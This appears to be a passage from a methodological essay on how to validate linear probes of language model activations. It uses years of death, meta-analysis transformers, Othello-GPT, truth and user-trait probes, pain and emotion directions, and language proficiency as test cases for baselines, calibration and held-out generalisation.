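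Misrepresentation is easy to look for when the true values are known. Suppose a model says Karl Popper died in 1984, when he actually died in 1994. If a probe finds the value the model uses, its output should be closer to 1984 than to 1994, even though that makes the probe less accurate. Across many people, the probe's errors should correlate with the model's. A researcher would first have to adjust for the true year, because the errors could also correlate if the probe and the model both placed early deaths too late and late deaths too early. Researchers can't run this check on fear, because without true values they can't tell an error from a correct output.

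### A worked test for year of death

The following test is an illustration. Different studies have run parts of it, mostly on Llama-2-7B.

The first step is to choose a baseline score that the probe should beat, before looking at any probe results. For historical figures, a baseline that uses only the spelling of the name reaches an R² of 0.60, and the probe on Llama-2-7B reaches 0.78. When there is no obvious baseline, *How High Is 0.6?* recommends reporting several, each using more information than the last.

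The next test measures how often the probe correctly orders pairs of people who died in the same century. Guessing gets half of them right. A probe on a blurred timeline also fails this test. If the random error is spread evenly, the probe needs an R² of about 0.996 to order three quarters of the pairs correctly.

A fairer comparison uses pairs of years with the same gap, some within a century, such as 1820 and 1860, and some across a boundary, such as 1780 and 1820. A probe that finds only the century would order every pair across a boundary correctly and guess on the others, while a probe that recovers the year with some error would do equally well on both kinds. If that probe's errors were normally distributed with a median size of 95 years, as large as Llama-2-7B's, it would order about 58% of these 40-year pairs correctly, ignoring shrinkage. For pairs 200 years apart, it would get 84%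 right.

The third step is to regress the probe's outputs on the true years and to check that the average outputs for successive centuries are equally spaced. If the probe is calibrated, the regression slope should equal R².

The fourth step is to leave out a whole century, fit the probe to the rest, and compare its predictions with the mean of the remaining years and with the predictions of a probe on static vectors. Barenholtz's results show why the static-vector baseline is useful. Static vectors for Wikipedia entities nearly matched Llama-2-7B on a random split, but when he left out longer periods in turn, the static vectors' R² was −0.27, compared with 0.19 for Llama-2-7B. The two scores come from somewhat different sets of people, and 0.19 is still poor. But this large difference, which did not show up on the random split, counts against the view that fixed associations explain everything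 the probe finds about dates.

Finally, the researcher can change the activations, keeping them within their natural range, so that the probe's output rises by 10, 20, 40 and 80 years, and ask the model each time when the person died. If the answers move by 5, 10, 20 and 40 years, the model preserves the intervals at half scale. The researcher should also check that the model's answers to unrelated questions, such as where the person was born, stay the same.

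| Step | Result that counts as failure | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | no better than spelling | the score is no evidence of anything beyond the name |
| Pairs | right across a boundary, guessing within a century | the probe finds centuries rather than years |
| Slope | unequal gaps between century averages | the scale is compressed, or the activations hold less about some periods |
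| Held-out century | no better than the mean of the other years | the probe has learned separate values for the periods it saw |
| Interventions | answers stay put, or jump | the model doesn't use this direction, or the direction doesn't preserve intervals |

A probe can fail an early step and pass a later one. In Emneby and colleagues' swaps, the direction that controlled birth years best had an R² of only 0.31. The steps therefore test different claims, and a single overall grade would not show which claims hold.

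### Models with an exact floor and ceiling

For real names, nobody knows how well the best possible predictor could do. Garg avoided this problem by training small transformers on a task from statistics called meta-analysis, which combines several studies of the same effect $\mu$. Study $i$ reports an estimate $x_i$ and its sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$. The true effects also vary between studies, with a variance $\tau^2$ that the model never receives:

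$$x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu,\ \sigma_i^2 + \tau^2), \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}, \qquad S_1 = \sum_i w_i$$

The best estimate of $\mu$ gives each study the weight $w_i$, which depends on $\tau^2$, so the model has to infer $\tau^2$ from how scattered the estimates are. Garg probed for $\log S_1$, the logarithm of the total weight. The floor is how well $\log S_1$ can be predicted from the sampling variances alone, and the ceiling is how well it can be predicted from the variances and estimates together. He could calculate both exactly because he had specified how the data are generated. He then changed the data so that most of the scatter came from sampling error.

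| R² for $\log S_1$, largest model | Original data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe's score fell mainly because the changed data revealed less about $\tau^2$, and its share of the headroom hardly changed.

However, the model got worse at its task. On the original data, its error was within 3% of that of an ideal predictor that is told $\tau^2$. On the changed data, its error was more than twice that predictor's. This may be partly because $\tau^2$ had become harder to infer, but the model probably also made poorer use of the information it had. A steady share of headroom is evidence for Harding's first criterion but not for the second.

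Garg used the same method on scGPT, a model of gene activity. He tested it first on simulated genes, where the reference points were exact, and then on real cells, where he had to estimate them. The probe scored 0.81 on one set of cells and 0.57 on another. Sequencing depth, a technical property of the data, scored 0.60 on the first set and 0.13 on the second, so the probe's shares of the headroom were similar, at 57% and 52%.

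The choice of target also matters. Othello-GPT was trained on the moves of a board game, so the true state of the board is always known. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was 74% accurate, while a baseline that tracked who had placed each disc but ignored captures reached 80%. A probe for whether each disc belonged to the current player or the opponent was 99% accurate. A date probe could fail for the same reason if the model represented how many years ago an event happened and the target was the calendar year.

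### Truth and user traits

Garg also computed floors for *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which reported that language models represent the truth of a statement along a linear direction. Each floor was the accuracy of a classifier that saw only which short sequences of characters and words each statement contained. The classifier did little better than guessing on most sets of statements, but it was 97 to 99% accurate on the two sets that compare numbers. A high probe score on those two sets is therefore almost no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond the wording.

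The results were better when the probes were tested on a different kind of statement. After training on the two sets about numbers, the published probes were 97% accurate on statements that translate Spanish words into English, while the wording classifier performed at chance. The probes must rely on something that the two subjects share. The wording classifier is easy to beat here, though, because phrases from number comparisons hardly occur in statements about Spanish. Static word vectors would have been a harder baseline. Barenholtz also cites studies in which truth probes failed to generalise in basic ways.

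These probes detect whether a statement is true, which anyone can check. They don't test whether a model is being truthful, because that depends on what the model represents as true when it writes something false.

Wording explains far more of the results for user traits. Published probes detect a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with 94 to 98% accuracy. A classifier trained on the words of the conversations reached 92 to 98%, and every probe's accuracy fell within the classifier's margin of error. Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with given traits, so the text was meant to reveal those traits. When Garg trained the classifier on one model's conversations and tested it on another's, its accuracy dropped to between 76 and 90%. He concludes that the probes' accuracies neither show that the model represents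 the traits nor rule it out.

### Pain and emotion

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) reported a direction for pain in 25 open models. They wrote sentences about painful situations and control sentences about things such as fear, sadness and harmless sensations, all ending in "I feel:". The pain direction is the average activation for the pain sentences minus the average for the controls, after removing the directions along which the controls vary most. Barenholtz repeated the analysis with averaged static word vectors. The table gives the probability that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random control, where 0.5 is guessing.

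| Test | Keyword baseline | Static vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sentences | 0.73 | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| More templated sentences | 0.67 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.85–0.94 |
| Pain against intense positive experiences | – | 0.66–0.71 | separated in all 25 |

Static vectors perform about halfway between keywords and language models. The last row is the best evidence for the models because it tests whether the direction detects pain or only intensity. This is a test of discriminant validity, like checking whether a latitude probe detects anything besides the country.

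Subtracting the average of the controls pushed the pain direction away from the directions for fear and negative emotion, because the controls included sentences about both. The resulting low cosines, 0.12 and 0.21, had also been used to argue that the direction was specific to pain. When Tagliabue and colleagues used neutral sentences as the baseline in a second version of their paper, the cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77. Static vectors show the same pattern. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar problem with tests of empathy. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on both the judge's general view of people and how well the judge read a particular person.

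Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel a given emotion, without using its name or synonyms, and derived emotion directions from the model's activations. They had not released the stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories covering 12 emotions that another model had written from the same prompt. With static vectors, he could identify the emotion in stories on new topics 41 to 51% of the time, compared with 11% for always choosing the most frequent emotion. Directions built only from the vector for each emotion's name, without any stories, were right 28 to 33% of the time. So stories that avoid an emotion's name still contain vocabulary associated with it. Because the two sets of stories differ, we can't tell from these figures how much better Claude's activations would do.

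Barenholtz doesn't claim that the models lack representations of pain or emotion. Both studies also found that adding the directions to activations changed what the models did, which a comparison with word vectors can't explain.

### Language proficiency on new corpora

Language proficiency lies between dates and emotions, because it has an agreed scale but no exact true value. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan used probes to predict learners' levels on a common European scale from essays in nine collections and seven languages. They compared the probes with a baseline that used only essay length and average sentence and word length. On randomly held-out essays, the probes' agreement with the assigned levels was 0.141 higher than the baseline's. On collections absent from training, the difference fell to 0.043, so most of what the probes had learned beyond simple lengths didn't transfer.

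Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan also tried a probe that treats the levels as ordered without assuming they are equally spaced. It did not consistently outperform ordinary linear regression on new collections, so unequal spacing between levels doesn't explain the failure.

The labels may explain some of it. Some collections averaged three raters' grades, one converted rankings of essays into levels, and another used the level of the course the learner was taking. A probe could measure proficiency well and still disagree with labels that mean slightly different things in each collection. Almost all of the Italian collection also falls into two neighbouring levels, which makes high agreement harder to achieve. Years of death hardly have this labelling problem, since 1850 means the same in every dataset, so a failure is easier to attribute to the probe or the model.

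### Predicting activations from attributes

All of these probes predict an attribute from activations. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction. Their encoding probe is a ridge regression that predicts the activations from many attributes together. They then leave out one set of attributes, refit the probe, and measure how much more of the variance in the activations goes unexplained:

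$$\text{contribution of } Y_k = \text{UV}(Y \setminus Y_k) - \text{UV}(Y), \qquad \text{UV} = 1 - R^2$$

Here $Y$ is the full set of attributes and $Y_k$ is the set left out. The encoding probe measures different attributes on a single scale. In one speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker 95% of the time and the speech sound 70% of the time, but we can't tell from those figures which accounts for more of the activations. The encoding probe also takes account of correlations between attributes. When Shen and colleagues applied it to speech models and BERT, they found that grammar and vocabulary each made a separate contribution.

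They did not test dates or places, but the method would suit both. A researcher could predict the activations for historical figures from century, exact year, country, profession and word vectors, and then repeat the prediction without the exact year. A rise in unexplained variance on held-out people would mean that the activations vary with the year within centuries. The rise might be very small, since Barenholtz found that century labels account for less than 4% of the variation. Even so, a small rise wouldn't mean that the model ignores the year, because the method measures how much activations vary, not what the model uses. If two attributes are nearly interchangeable, leaving out either one changes little, so the researcher also has to leave out both together.

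### Whether a result on dates carries over

The best argument for testing on known quantities comes from the history of the thermometer. As Cronbach and Meehl tell it, people first judged temperature by touch, and they valued the mercury column because it roughly agreed with touch. The column then proved better than touch, because different observers got the same reading and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists now speak of the temperature of the Sun, which no one can touch. An instrument first checked against a crude method can therefore go on to measure things that the crude method cannot.

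Many faults of probes also come from their mathematics rather than from the attribute they measure. Least squares shrinks the gaps between values and can favour directions along which activations hardly vary, whether the target is a year or a level of fear. A method that fails for these reasons on dates, where we can check the error, will probably fail on emotions too.

But physicists also had a theory of heat that explained why mercury expands and connected ordinary temperatures to the Sun's. No comparable theory connects a model's direction for years to its direction for fear. Encyclopedias print dates of death next to people's names, and a model learns to reproduce them as numbers, but writers don't give a character's fear a numerical value. A method that passes on dates can find a scale where one exists, but a model might have no scale for fear, only loose associations that a regression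 turns into numbers.

Failure on dates may not carry over to truth either. Llama-2-7B's probe orders people badly within a century, perhaps because the model has learned little about when obscure people died. The same method might work well for truth, which matters in almost every text. To separate a bad method from missing knowledge, researchers could test only people whose dates the model gives correctly when asked.

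Sofroniew and colleagues partly get around the lack of true values by using scenarios that vary one quantity and keep the wording almost the same. For instance, a story might say that a hiker has been lost for one, three or nine days. Fear should rise with the number of days, so the scenarios can test whether a probe's readings are in the right order, but not whether they are correctly spaced, because nobody knows how much more frightening nine days are than three. A probe could also pass by tracking the number itself instead of fear. A researcher could check for this by varying a number that shouldn't matter, such as the length of the trail.

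Some quantities have exact values that people rarely write down, such as the number of characters so far in a line of text or the hidden variance in Garg's meta-analyses. They are more comparable than dates to a character's fear in a story, because a model has to work them out, as it would have to work out the fear. But the model needs these two quantities to do its tasks well. Nobody has shown that predicting the next word of a story requires a model to track how afraid a character is, rather than which words tend to follow.
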